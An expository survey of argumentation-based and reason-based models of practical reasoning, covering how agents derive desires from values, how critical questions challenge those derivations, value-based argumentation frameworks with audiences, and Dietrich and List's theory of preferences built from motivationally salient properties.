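In *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) argued that comparing the states before and after an action can miss values that the action promotes. Under the 2007 labels, any two actions that led from one state to the same new state had the same effect on every value. But people often care how they reach a state, and they value some actions for their own sake. Someone may walk round the block just to enjoy the sunshine. The 2009 paper therefore allows an action itself to promote a value and adds an argument scheme without a goal.

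The later Δ rules don't fully preserve this idea, since they refer only to the goals that hold in the current and target states. A designer could work around this by adding a proposition such as "has had a walk today", but that would wrongly describe the walker as wanting to have walked rather than wanting to walk.

### When to work overtime

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example about working hours best illustrates how a desire can come and go while the agent's values stay fixed. They imagine a worker with two values, Money and Leisure, who earns 10 an hour, works eight hours a day and has the other sixteen free. Θ defines income as hours worked multiplied by the hourly rate, so the worker now earns 80 a day.

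Workers can care about these values in different ways. A maximiser always counts more income as promoting Money and less as demoting it. A satisficer cares about income only up to a threshold, so a rise promotes Money only if current income is below the threshold, and a fall demotes Money only if it leaves income below the threshold. Similar rules relate free time to Leisure.

Suppose that a worker is a satisficer about both values, with thresholds of 85 for income and 15 for free hours. The rules give these results:

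| Change in hours worked | Income | Free hours | Money | Leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 80 to 90 | 16 to 15 | + | = |
| 9 to 10 | 90 to 100 | 15 to 14 | = | − |
| 9 to 8 | 90 to 80 | 15 to 16 | − | = |

At eight hours, the worker's income is too low, and a ninth hour would raise it without taking free time below the threshold, so the worker wants the overtime. At nine hours, the worker no longer wants to add an hour, because income is already above 85. A tenth hour would not promote Money and would demote Leisure. Going back to eight hours would demote Money, so the worker has a reason to stay at nine.

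A worker who maximises both values, by contrast, always has a reason to work longer and a reason not to, because every extra hour promotes Money and demotes Leisure. The desire for overtime prevails at both eight and nine hours if the worker ranks Money higher, and at neither if Leisure ranks higher.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare eight kinds of worker, who differ in whether they maximise or satisfice each of two values, Money and Leisure, and in which they rank higher. They assume that no worker will drop below a threshold already met for one value to gain more of the other. With these thresholds, seven of the eight would take the ninth hour. Only the worker who maximises both values and ranks Money higher would take the tenth. Knowing how someone ranks Money and Leisure is therefore not enough to predict whether they will want overtime.

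The example also implies that cutting pay can make people want to work more. Suppose another worker needs only 75 a day, also wants at least fifteen free hours, and is content with eight hours at 10. If the rate falls to 9, eight hours bring in only 72, while nine bring in 81, so the worker now wants a ninth hour. If the rate rises to 11, the worker has no new reason to work longer. A colleague with the same income threshold who always wants more leisure could drop to seven hours and still earn 77. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. In the classic case, a poor household buys more bread when bread becomes more expensive, because it can no longer afford ham.

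The first worker can explain why the ninth hour is attractive. The worker earns 80, needs 85 and would still have enough free time. But this explanation depends heavily on the threshold of 85, which is simply built into the model. If 85 is what the rent and the shopping cost, a fuller set of definitions could derive it. If it is just the figure the worker has in mind, part of the desire's explanation is still a given.

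The labels also don't indicate magnitude. For a money maximiser, an extra hour's pay and an extra month's pay both count as +, so choosing between two offers of overtime requires more information than these rules provide.

### Deriving desires from other desires

In *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Practical Reasoning* (2007), the computer scientists Iyad Rahwan and Leila Amgoud had already proposed that agents should derive some of their desires. They use separate systems of arguments for what to believe, which desires to adopt and which plans to follow. Their desire-generation rules derive new desires from an agent's beliefs and existing desires. For example, an agent that wants to attend a conference and believes the keynote speech will be interesting might then want to attend the speech.

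Such a rule could also produce the desire for overtime. If the worker wants an adequate income and believes that 80 is inadequate, the worker will want a ninth hour. The two approaches can therefore derive many of the same desires, but Rahwan and Amgoud's agent derives them from basic desires, while Atkinson and Bench-Capon's agent derives them from values. Whether this difference matters depends on whether valuing an adequate income really differs from wanting one.

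Atkinson and Bench-Capon also claim a smaller advantage. Rahwan and Amgoud write desires as conditions that can be true or false, but name them like actions, such as attending the speech. In the value-based model, the agent wants to make a particular transition, so it is clear both what the agent would do and what state it would reach.

The approaches also settle conflicts differently. Rahwan and Amgoud compare desires by a measure similar to utility, which they call "worth", and by the cost of the resources needed to satisfy them. ("Worth" here does not mean what is good about a thing.) Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a ranking of values. In both cases somebody has to supply the numbers or the ranking.

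*A constrained argumentation system for practical reasoning* (Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2008) describes a related system that uses "justified" in a much weaker sense. In it, an agent forms intentions from desires that are both justified and feasible. As Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe it, a desire is justified if it holds in the current state, and feasible if the agent has a plan to satisfy it. A desire for an umbrella could count as justified because it is raining and the agent has a rule that links rain to umbrellas, even if the agent can't explain what is good about staying dry.

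### From wishes to goals

Other work begins with desires and considers which of them an agent should act on. In *Desires and Defaults*, Thomason (2010) distinguishes wishes from wants. Wishes are immediate desires, which may be impossible to satisfy or may conflict with one another. Wants are the desires that survive as practical goals. Someone may wish to take a long holiday and to save money this year, but be unable to do both.

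Thomason represents both beliefs and desires as defaults, which are rules that lead to a conclusion unless something blocks it. When defaults conflict, an agent may have several sets of conclusions it could reasonably accept. But beliefs must take priority over desires. Suppose a hiker believes it will rain and that the rain will make her wet, but she wants to stay dry. If her desire could override her beliefs, she could conclude that she will stay dry because she wants to.

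Giving beliefs priority still allows some wishful thinking. Someone who would like decaf coffee may know that she can have it only if the café serves it, but not know whether it does. The rules would let her conclude that the café serves decaf, since none of her beliefs conflicts with this. Thomason solves the problem by having the agent choose its goals and its plan together. The agent can accept an outcome only if it follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of the plan. While planning, the agent can also drop a goal that turns out to require too much.

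Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model has a similar safeguard, because an agent derives a desire only for a transition that some possible joint action would bring about. A person who can't get time off work may still long for a holiday, and may be able to explain why by citing her values, but the model can't derive her desire. It therefore describes wants in Thomason's sense better than it describes wishes.

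In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason examine how a standing desire leads to a goal on a particular occasion. In their example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He has a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime and knows he needs toothpaste to do so. A rule then gives him a desire for toothpaste with the same priority as his desire to brush. More generally, if a circumstance makes an action desirable and the action needs a resource, that circumstance also makes having the resource desirable.

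The traveller doesn't know where to buy toothpaste and has no time to find out, so he can't complete a plan to buy it. Because the plan fails, he forms a further desire, to know where a drugstore is. Later he happens to walk past one, recognises his opportunity and buys the toothpaste. His desire to find a drugstore depended on his desire to brush his teeth, and would have disappeared if he had stopped wanting to brush them.

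Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2014 and 2016 models could not easily derive this desire, because they cover only one step ahead, and buying toothpaste in the afternoon may not promote any of the traveller's values until bedtime. Their other work deals with longer sequences. For example, Bench-Capon and Atkinson include a scheme for justifying booking a theatre ticket now because the agent can't see the play tomorrow without one.

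Wassel and Thomason also show why a threshold can be too crude. A robot that forms the goal of recharging only when its battery falls below 50 per cent would have no reason to recharge at 90 per cent, even if it had nothing else to do and was standing next to a charging station. They suggest that any charge below 100 per cent should make recharging desirable, with a priority that rises as the battery runs down. The same criticism applies to the overtime worker, who loses all interest in money at 85 even if getting more would require no sacrifice.

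Wassel and Thomason's approach has trouble with compromises. They describe a dieter who wants a slice of cheesecake exactly as much as he wants to keep to his diet. A low-calorie dessert would be a reasonable compromise, but he has no desire for one, and his two existing desires lead only to eating the cheesecake or keeping to the diet. They leave this as an open problem.

Starting from values makes this case easier. Suppose that the dieter values pleasure and health, that any dessert promotes pleasure, and that breaking the diet demotes health. The cheesecake then promotes pleasure but demotes health, while the low-calorie dessert promotes pleasure without affecting health. He can therefore derive a desire for the low-calorie dessert, which he didn't want before. This solution is a little too easy, because the rules can't represent the fact that he would enjoy the cheesecake more. Still,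 it shows an advantage of reasoning from something more general than a desire for a particular dish.

### What the model assumes

The derivation must start from a set of values, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon give no argument for the values in their examples. The trains value Progress and Safety because the designers gave them those values. The same model would let a train that valued Noise derive a desire to sound its horn outside a hospital at night.

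The agent also needs to rank its values when they conflict. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* is the source of this method, in which whether one argument defeats another depends partly on how important their values are. For example, when a train is waiting to enter a tunnel, the argument for entering appeals to Progress and the objection appeals to Safety. The objection wins if Safety ranks higher.

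Bench-Capon shows that a reasoner may have to accept some arguments however she ranks the values. The worker's ninth hour is a simple case. It promotes Money and demotes nothing, so the worker can defend the desire for it without claiming that Money matters more than Leisure.

When values conflict, their ranking alone can determine what an agent chooses. Suppose the eastbound train has stopped in the tunnel and the westbound train is waiting outside. If the westbound train ranks Progress above Safety, it will choose to go in, even though it expects a crash. It can point out that going in promotes Progress, and it may have made no mistake about the facts or in its reasoning.

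## How a derived desire can be challenged

If someone says only that he wants to catch the 1.30 train to London, there isn't much to argue about, but his desire is easier to challenge once he explains it. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a traveller in Liverpool whose friend is in London and about to leave for Australia. The traveller could say that he wants to be in London before 4.30, that he wants to see his friend before the friend leaves, or that friendship requires it. Each answer invites a different counter-proposal. If he just wants to be in London by 4.30, he could drive. If he wants to see his friend, he could say goodbye at Heathrow Airport. If he is acting out of friendship, a telephone call and an apology might be enough, and he needn't want to travel at all.

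### The critical questions

Walton attached four critical questions to his argument scheme. Atkinson and her co-authors had split his "goal" into three, which let them split his questions into sixteen. In 2007, Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a seventeenth, about whether other agents' actions might lead to a different result. The table groups all seventeen by the part of the derivation they challenge, with examples for the agent who wants lager.

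| Part of the derivation | What an opponent can ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as the agent believes? Are they even possible? | You're hot, but you aren't thirsty. |
| From action to goal | Is the action possible? Will it have the stated consequences? Are those consequences possible? Do they include the goal? Can anyone achieve the goal? Will other agents do their part? | Lager won't quench your thirst. |
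| From goal to value | Does achieving the goal promote the value? | You'll be no happier afterwards. |
| Other effects on values | Does the action demote this value or another one? Does it promote another? Does it rule out an action that would promote another? | You have to drive home. |
| Alternatives | Could the agent get the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value in another way? | Water would do. |
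| The value | Is it a legitimate value? | Happiness isn't worth pursuing. |

These challenges weaken the derivation to different degrees. If the agent isn't thirsty, the derivation fails. If water would do just as well, the agent still has a reason to want to quench its thirst, but less reason to want lager in particular. An opponent can also agree that the agent should order the lager but justify it differently, for example on the grounds that drinking with friends promotes friendship.

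The definitions in Θ and the rules in Δ give an opponent more to challenge than bare labels did. If someone doubts that a goal promotes a value, the agent has to produce a rule, which the opponent can dispute. The opponent can also question the definitions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of a four-sided regular figure whose every edge point is the same distance from its centre. An agent can write down this definition but cannot achieve the goal of drawing the figure, because it would be a square circle.

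Atkinson and colleagues recommend settling disputes about facts and language before disputes about what is best. They illustrate why with an example in which three agents discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing, which is cheap. Jay replies that the patient's platelets are too sticky and that aspirin would make the patient safer. Kay objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could cause ulcers unless the patient also takes a drug to reduce stomach acid. Jay then suggests a different anti-clotting drug, which is expensive. The choice now seems to depend on whether safety matters more than cost, until El reports that the acid-reducing drug is available, which removes the objection to aspirin. As long as the others accept El's view that aspirin is preferable to the expensive drug, they can choose aspirin however they rank safety and cost.

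The question of whether a value is legitimate gets the weakest treatment. Atkinson and colleagues class it as a dispute about representation, which the parties should mostly avoid by agreeing on their terms beforehand. In the formal model, the challenge is that the value isn't a member of the set V. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful and someone told Othello that his kind of honour isn't worth serving, the model could record this objection only as a claim that honour isn't in V.

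### Mary and Jane

In 2006, Atkinson and her co-authors classed whether a goal promotes a value as a question about what is true. By 2014, Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought the answer should nearly always depend on the agent, because such judgements normally have a subjective element. They illustrate this with two women facing the same choice.

Mary and Jane each have a partner in the UK and a job offer in Australia. The job would make either of them rich and famous, but her partner would stay behind. They agree that a person is successful if she is rich and famous, and separated if she and her partner are in different countries. They also share the values Money, Relationship and Happiness. Becoming rich promotes Money. Relationship depends only on having a partner, so moving doesn't affect it.

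Jane and Mary have different rules for Happiness. Under Jane's rule, a change promotes Happiness if she is successful afterwards, whether or not she was successful before. Mary's rules don't include success. If she has a partner, a change promotes Happiness when it leaves them together and demotes it when it leaves them separated.

| Value | Effect of moving for Jane | Effect of moving for Mary |
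|---|---|---|
| Money | + | + |
| Relationship | = | = |
| Happiness | + | − |

Jane has two reasons to move and none against, so she will go. Mary will stay if she ranks Happiness above Money. They could rank all three values in the same order, even with Relationship first. They want different things because Jane expects to cope with living apart from her partner and Mary doesn't.

Mary and Jane can each challenge the other's rules. Mary can ask whether Jane will really be happy in a long-distance relationship. Jane can ask whether Mary will be unhappy about having given up her chance of success. These are partly predictions, which evidence could help test. If Jane was miserable the last time she lived apart from her partner, she should probably reconsider. But if by "happiness" Jane means a sense of achievement, evidence that she will be lonely doesn't show that her rule is wrong, and Mary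 would have to argue that Jane's idea of happiness is too narrow. Jane's rule looks the same whether she is predicting how she will feel or saying what happiness is, so Mary has to find out which she means.

Suppose that each woman convinces the other, so that both accept all the rules. For each of them, moving would now promote Happiness by making her successful and demote it by separating her from her partner. Ranking Happiness against Money doesn't resolve this conflict, because both rules concern Happiness, so they also need to rank the rules. If Jane ranks the rule about success first and Mary the rule about separation, they will still choose differently, even though they agree on the facts, the values, the order of the values and every rule.

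Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a general principle such as loss aversion could set this priority. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described loss aversion as a tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. If rules about losses take priority, both women should stay in the UK. A stronger version of the principle puts avoiding losses ahead of the ranking of values. Mary would then stay even if she ranked Money above Happiness, because by moving she would lose some Happiness and gain only Money.

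But loss aversion is a finding about how people tend to choose, and Jane can reasonably ask why she should choose that way. How it applies also depends on how someone words the rules. Jane's rule treats success as a gain. If she had written instead that passing up success demotes Happiness, staying would also involve a loss, and loss aversion would no longer settle her choice.

### Arguments and their audiences

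When an objection appeals to a different value, value-based argumentation decides whether it succeeds. The method builds on the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which others. In Dung's frameworks, every attack succeeds unless some other argument defeats the attacker. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe how Bench-Capon relaxed this by assigning each argument a value and introducing audiences, where an audience is an ordering of the values. An argument A defeats an argument B for an audience if

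- A attacks B, and
- the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

In one example, Sarah can't afford both a holiday and a new car, so the argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday. Sarah cares more about what the holiday would give her, so for her the attack fails, and she keeps her old car. Jeremy loves cars, so for him the same attack succeeds, and he gives up the holiday. Neither is mistaken about the price of cars or the consequences of buying one.

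The idea of an audience comes from *The New Rhetoric*, by the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who held that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on the people it addresses. Perelman, who had a background in law, thought that people can oppose each other over a decision without having made any error of logic or calculation. They may instead disagree about which rule applies, which ends to pursue, what their values mean or how to interpret the facts. An ordering of values can represent Sarah and Jeremy's disagreement about ends, but not Mary and Jane's disagreement about what happiness involves.

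The same method applies to public policy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss a government that wants to reduce road deaths. It could install speed cameras, which would intrude on privacy, or pay to educate motorists. Suppose everyone expects either policy to save lives, and the government ranks its budget above everything else, which rules out education. If it ranks life above freedom, the privacy objection fails and it should install cameras. If it ranks freedom higher, the objection succeeds and it should do neither. Swapping two values in the ranking changes what the government has reason to want, and many people would find either ordering reasonable.

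If the government can afford education and ranks life above both budget and freedom, it can defend each policy as a way to save lives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would then favour education, because it saves lives without intruding on freedom. So a value can affect a decision even when a higher-ranked value outweighs it.

An audience can't ignore facts by ranking its values conveniently. Bench-Capon's method assigns factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank highest. The man in Williams's example can't resist the objection that his glass contains petrol, not gin, however highly he ranks pleasure.

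This method can't settle the conflict that arises when Mary and Jane pool their rules. Both arguments are based on the same value, Happiness, so no audience can rank one argument's value above the other's, and each argument defeats the other.

### Arguing about what a value means

Some years before the Mary and Jane example was published, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues complained in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* that agents could cite their values but couldn't explain what those values meant. They treat a value as a "perspective", a way of ordering possible outcomes. The perspective of fun, for example, orders houses by how much fun they would be to live in. An agent then breaks each perspective down into more concrete ones until it reaches features it can check, such as price, floor area and neighbourhood.

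In their example, two agents are looking for a house and both value fun. One likes having people around and going out with friends, so it takes fun to mean living somewhere central. The other takes it to mean living close to nature. Both also value comfort, which they take to include quiet and space, but the second agent adds parking because it has a car. The same neighbourhood can therefore promote fun for one agent and demote it for the other.

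The link between an aspect and a value is a defeasible rule, one that allows exceptions. If centrality contributes to fun, then the more central of two houses is presumably more fun. An opponent can deny that centrality contributes to fun, perhaps because city centres are noisy, or can point out an aspect that the agent has forgotten. For instance, an agent that judges the cost of a house by its purchase price alone has left out heating, maintenance and taxes.

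This approach can also handle the conflict that the pooled rules created. When two arguments attack each other, van der Weide and colleagues ignore the perspectives they share and compare the rest. Both of Mary's arguments use Happiness, so she can ignore it and compare success with being together. She no longer needs a separate kind of priority for her rules, because she ranks the aspects of a value the same way she ranks values.

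She still has to supply that ranking, and a strict ranking can give strange results. The first house-buyer lives in a suburb and is considering a $220,000 house downtown. This agent ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort. The downtown house would be more fun, but the agent stays put because that costs nothing. By the same reasoning, it would turn down any house that wasn't free, however fun or comfortable. Van der Weide and colleagues notice a milder form of the problem, in which a suburban house beats a central one because it is a dollar cheaper. They suggest that considering the size of such differences might help.

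They also leave open how an agent could justify calling a certain level of something satisfactory. It might compare that level with its present situation, the result of doing nothing, or what others achieve. The same question applies to the overtime worker's threshold of 85.

### Who supplies the ranking

The rules in Δ let an opponent question why the agent thinks a change promotes a value, but they don't give the agent any way to defend its ranking of values.

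Who provides that ranking depends on the conversation. If Jane wants to persuade Mary to take the job, Atkinson and Bench-Capon would say that Mary's ranking determines which arguments work. If Mary cares more about happiness than wealth, it is no use telling her that the job will make her rich. Jane has to find an argument that succeeds on Mary's ranking or get her to change it. When people deliberate together, none of them can impose a ranking, so part of their task is finding one they can all accept. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that in government, advisers can be the authorities on facts while ministers decide which values matter most.

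Courts can look for a ranking of values in earlier decisions. In the New York case of Pierson v Post (1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument for Post was that the law should encourage hunting vermin because it is useful. The court held that Post had never possessed the fox, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon think it preferred clear law to encouraging useful activity. Later courts can follow that preference, and some computer models of legal reasoning derive rankings from precedents. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that value preferences can differ between jurisdictions and change over time. A precedent gives a court authority for a ranking, which Mary doesn't have for decisions about her own life, but it doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

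The philosopher John Searle objected to treating a ranking as the starting point, because he thought ordered preferences typically result from practical reasoning. Atkinson and colleagues find this more plausible than the view that everyone chooses by consulting a ranking they already have. Mary might have no settled view about money and happiness until the job offer makes her think about it. If so, a model that needs her ranking before it can evaluate her arguments leaves out some of her reasoning.

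The computer scientist Sanjay Modgil developed frameworks that let people argue about rankings, because an argument can attack another argument's attack. Suppose that Mary's argument for moving appeals to Money, her argument for staying appeals to Happiness, and each attacks the other. The claim that Happiness matters more than Money attacks the first argument's attack on the second. The claim that Money matters more attacks the second argument's attack on the first, and these two claims also attack each other. An opponent can therefore dispute the ranking within the framework. But in the version that Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe, the audience's ordering still settles which claim prevails.

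Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), used values to determine which premises an agent will argue from. ASPIC+ is a general system for building arguments from premises and rules. For each value, an agent gives a proposition a weight and sets a minimum weight that it will accept. If a proposition has a weight of 2 for some value and the agent's minimum is 3, the agent won't use it. An agent can also be indifferent, in which case the value doesn't exclude the proposition. This addresses another disagreement that Perelman described, about how people characterise the facts.

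In this framework, people can agree on a conclusion without sharing a reason for it. Suppose one friend thinks Mary shouldn't move because she would miss her partner, another thinks so because she would hate the work, and each refuses to use the other's premise. Wallner and colleagues define the collective result as the set of arguments that every agent accepts. Here it would include neither friend's argument, because the arguments start from different premises.

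An agent in this framework avoids premises that conflict with its values and adds the opposite claims to its own premises. Wallner and colleagues exempt axioms, which no agent can remove, but not ordinary factual premises. A man whose values exclude the premise that the glass contains petrol could therefore end up arguing that it doesn't, unless the designer makes that premise an axiom. Bench-Capon rules out this kind of wishful thinking by requiring every audience to rank truth highest.

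The weights and minimums are inputs, like the rankings in the earlier models. A friend can learn from them why Mary refuses to argue from a certain premise, but the framework gives Mary no way to explain why she set a minimum at 3 rather than 2.

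## Preferences built from the properties of options

Economists usually take preferences as given, much as Wallner and colleagues do with an agent's minimums. *Where do preferences come from* (Dietrich and List, 2010) tries to explain how preferences arise. Dietrich and List suggest that a person prefers one option to another because of the options' properties, and that only some of those properties motivate her at any one time. Her preferences can therefore change while something more basic stays the same.

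### From properties to preferences

A property is anything that an option either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. An agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently motivate her, which Dietrich and List call "motivationally salient". For example, after having gallstones, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and no longer care whether it tastes rich.

The second ingredient is the weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. If {fast, big} ≥ {fast}, the agent ranks being both fast and big at least as high as being fast alone. The weighing relation stays fixed when the motivational state changes.

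Let M(x) be the set of properties in M that option x has. The rule that yields a preference is

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y)

where x ≽ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y. In other words, she ignores every property that isn't salient and compares the options by what is left.

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) call the salient properties motivating reasons. They imagine a buyer choosing between three cars. The Monster Hummer is fast and big, the Sports Beetle is fast and green, and the Family Hybrid is big and green. The buyer ranks any one property above none, any pair above either of its properties alone, and all three pairs equally. Among single properties, she ranks fast above big, big above green, and green above fast.

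| Salient properties | What counts for the Hummer | What counts for the Beetle | What counts for the Hybrid | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | Fast | Nothing | Hummer and Beetle tie, Hybrid last |
| Fast, green | Fast | Fast, green | Green | Beetle, then Hybrid, then Hummer |
| Fast, big | Fast, big | Fast | Big | Hummer, then Beetle, then Hybrid |
| Fast, big, green | Fast, big | Fast, green | Big, green | All three tie |

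When only speed is salient, the buyer prefers the Hummer to the Hybrid. If greenness becomes salient too, she prefers the Hybrid. She ranked green above fast all along, but that ranking didn't affect her preference until greenness motivated her.

Her ranking of single properties goes round in a circle, like the stamp collector's preferences. Yet her preferences between cars are transitive in every state, because no car on the market has exactly one of the three properties. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, a buyer moved by all three properties would have to put those cars in a consistent order, and the circle would disappear. (The reversal in the table doesn't depend on the circle. It only requires that she rank green above fast and fast above nothing.)

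Suppose the buyer sees two cars at a time, and only the properties that distinguish them become salient. She will choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer and the Hummer over the Beetle, so her choices form a circle. Dietrich and List can explain these choices, which standard theory can't, but a dealer could still use her as a money pump by showing her the cars in pairs.

### The axioms and the theorem

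Dietrich and List state two axioms that limit how an agent's preferences may vary between states, since the freedom to choose salient properties might otherwise let the model fit any preferences. They assume that the agent's preferences in each state are complete and transitive.

- Axiom 1: for any options x and y and any possible state M, if M(x) = M(y), the agent is indifferent between x and y in M.
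- Axiom 2: for any options x and y and any possible states M and M′, where M′ contains everything in M, if x and y both lack every property that M′ adds, then x ≽ y in M if and only if x ≽ y in M′.

Axiom 1 forbids preferring one of two options that are alike in every salient respect. A buyer who cares only about speed can't prefer the Hummer to the Beetle if the two are equally fast. Axiom 2 forbids a preference from changing just because the agent starts to care about something that neither option has. If a diner begins to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, that shouldn't affect her ranking of two dinners without wine.

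Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves alcohol. Thinking about Bordeaux puts him in a more refined mood, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. They reply that a second property, which the vegan restaurant has, must have become salient along with the wine: the sophistication of the food. This is plausible, but a defender of the axiom could give the same kind of reply whenever the axiom seemed to fail. The axiom has content only if we can tell independently which properties are salient.

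The theorem requires that if M₁ and M₂ are possible states, the state containing just the properties they share is also possible. Given this condition, the agent's preferences across all possible states satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if there is a single weighing relation ≥ such that, for every possible state M and all options x and y, x ≽ y in M exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

The rule implies the axioms because options with the same salient properties must tie, and adding salient properties that neither option has does not change M(x) or M(y).

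For the other direction, suppose that x and y have the same salient properties in M as two other options, x′ and y′, have in M′. Consider the state containing only the properties that M and M′ share. Moving from M to this state removes no property that x or y has, so by Axiom 2 the agent ranks x and y as before. The same is true of x′ and y′ when we move from M′. In the shared state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, so by Axiom 1 the agent is indifferent between them, and likewise between y and y′. By transitivity, she ranks x against y just as she ranks x′ against y′. Her preference therefore depends only on the two combinations of properties, so her preferences determine the weighing relation.

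The condition on states is necessary. Suppose one option has properties P and Q, another has P and R, and a third has none of these, and suppose the only possible states are {P, Q}, {P, R} and {P, Q, R}. The agent could rank having only P above having none of the properties in the first state, and below it in the second, without violating either axiom. No single weighing relation fits both rankings. If {P} were also a possible state, her preferences there would have to agree with both, which is impossible.

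The axioms don't require each property to count for the same amount in every combination. The car buyer prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid when speed and size are salient, but she is indifferent between them when greenness also becomes salient, even though both cars are green. Dietrich and List could rule this out by strengthening Axiom 2 so that a newly salient property never affects the ranking of two options that both have it or both lack it. If every subset of a possible state is also possible, Axiom 1 and this stronger axiom yield a separable weighing relation, in which adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order.

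They prefer the weaker axiom, though it fits the ordinary idea of a reason less well. They point out that without separability, one needs further information to say whether a property counts for or against the options that have it, because it might count in favour of one option and against another, depending on what else is salient.

The model makes testable predictions when combined with a hypothesis about the agent's psychology. For example, if no more than three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference in any state. Someone who reliably distinguished nine levels in one state would refute the combined theory.

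### Changing preferences without new information

In Jeffrey's theory, the man with the glass of petrol changes his preference only because he learns something. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that some preferences change in other ways. They describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a person who gives up racist preferences after making friends with a neighbour. These people may learn something along the way, but new information doesn't seem enough to explain the changes.

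The 2013 paper extends the theory to uncertain prospects. If the options are varied enough, a function W gives each combination of properties a number, and the value of outcome x in state M is W(M(x)). Suppose the man knows that his glass contains gin and has always known that gin gives him a hangover. Drinking scores 10 when only the good taste is salient and −5 when the hangover is salient too, while leaving the glass has no salient properties and scores 0. Once the hangover becomes salient, he no longer wants the gin, even though he hasn't revised any probability. This may be what happens in Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy.

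An economist could try to redescribe such a change as learning, by treating each original option as a gamble over more detailed outcomes and saying that the man has learned which outcomes are likely. Dietrich and List object that he would need to have already assigned some probability to every relevant outcome, so he could never begin to care about something he had not thought of. Learning also tends to be irreversible, since each new fact rules out possibilities, whereas a property can become salient and later stop being salient. They mention a poor person who becomes rich and stops caring about the aspects of life that matter to the poor, without forgetting any facts about poverty.

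Dietrich and List's most persuasive example is a man fighting an addiction to alcohol who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He expects its attractions to become salient and reverse his preference, though he needn't expect to learn anything about wine. An economist could model him with a much more detailed set of outcomes, but Dietrich and List think this would credit him with implausibly complicated beliefs.

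### Comparison with multi-attribute utility

Decision analysts have long scored options by their attributes. In multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed, a house might receive separate scores for fun, quiet and cheapness. In the simplest version, the house's utility is the sum of these scores.

Dietrich and List's 2011 model is very close to this. It represents each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which are salient. Given versions of their axioms, continuous preferences and at least three dimensions that can affect preferences, they prove that the utility of option x is

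u(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over the salient dimensions j

where xⱼ is the option's position on dimension j and vⱼ gives the value of that position.

Suppose a central house scores 8 for fun, 2 for quiet and 3 for cheapness, while a suburban house scores 4, 7 and 4. An analyst who adds all three scores gets 13 for the central house and 15 for the suburban one. But a buyer who isn't thinking about noise compares 11 with 8 and prefers the central house. She changes her mind when she starts to consider quiet. Because the scores measure degrees, a one-dollar difference in price doesn't have to decide between two houses, whereas it did under van der Weide and colleagues' strict ranking.

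The arithmetic is familiar, since an analyst could describe the same change as raising the weight on quiet from zero. Dietrich and List add a constraint on how an agent's preferences in different states fit together. With ten dimensions, there are 1,024 possible sets of salient dimensions, and each might need its own utility function without the axioms, which reduce the number needed to ten, one for each dimension. If quiet stops being salient and later becomes salient again, it must count for exactly as much as before.

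In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the theory as a "rebranded" multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. He likes multi-attribute utility theory, but he doubts whether the flexibility is useful and whether the salient properties are really the agent's reasons.

### Are salient properties reasons?

The flexibility can be used to explain framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same option lead to different choices. Schwarz thinks this requires distinguishing properties that necessarily belong to the same options, and that an outcome might then no longer determine a list of properties. Dietrich and List allow two descriptions to count as different properties even if they are true of exactly the same options. So they can say that a yoghurt is always both "90 per cent fat-free" and "10 per cent fat", and that its label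 determines which property is salient. But suppose a shopper sees two identical yoghurts side by side with different labels, and prefers the one labelled "fat-free". Both yoghurts have both properties, so Axiom 1 requires her to be indifferent. To allow for her preference, Dietrich and List would have to include the label among the properties she cares about, which supports Schwarz's suspicion.

Schwarz also thinks the flexibility is unnecessary when a choice depends on which other options are available. Someone may take a biscuit from a full plate but refuse the last one because taking it would be rude. Their concern for politeness can stay the same while the politeness of taking a biscuit changes. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) also allows for this explanation, since the salient properties can include whether an option conforms to a social norm in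 a particular context.

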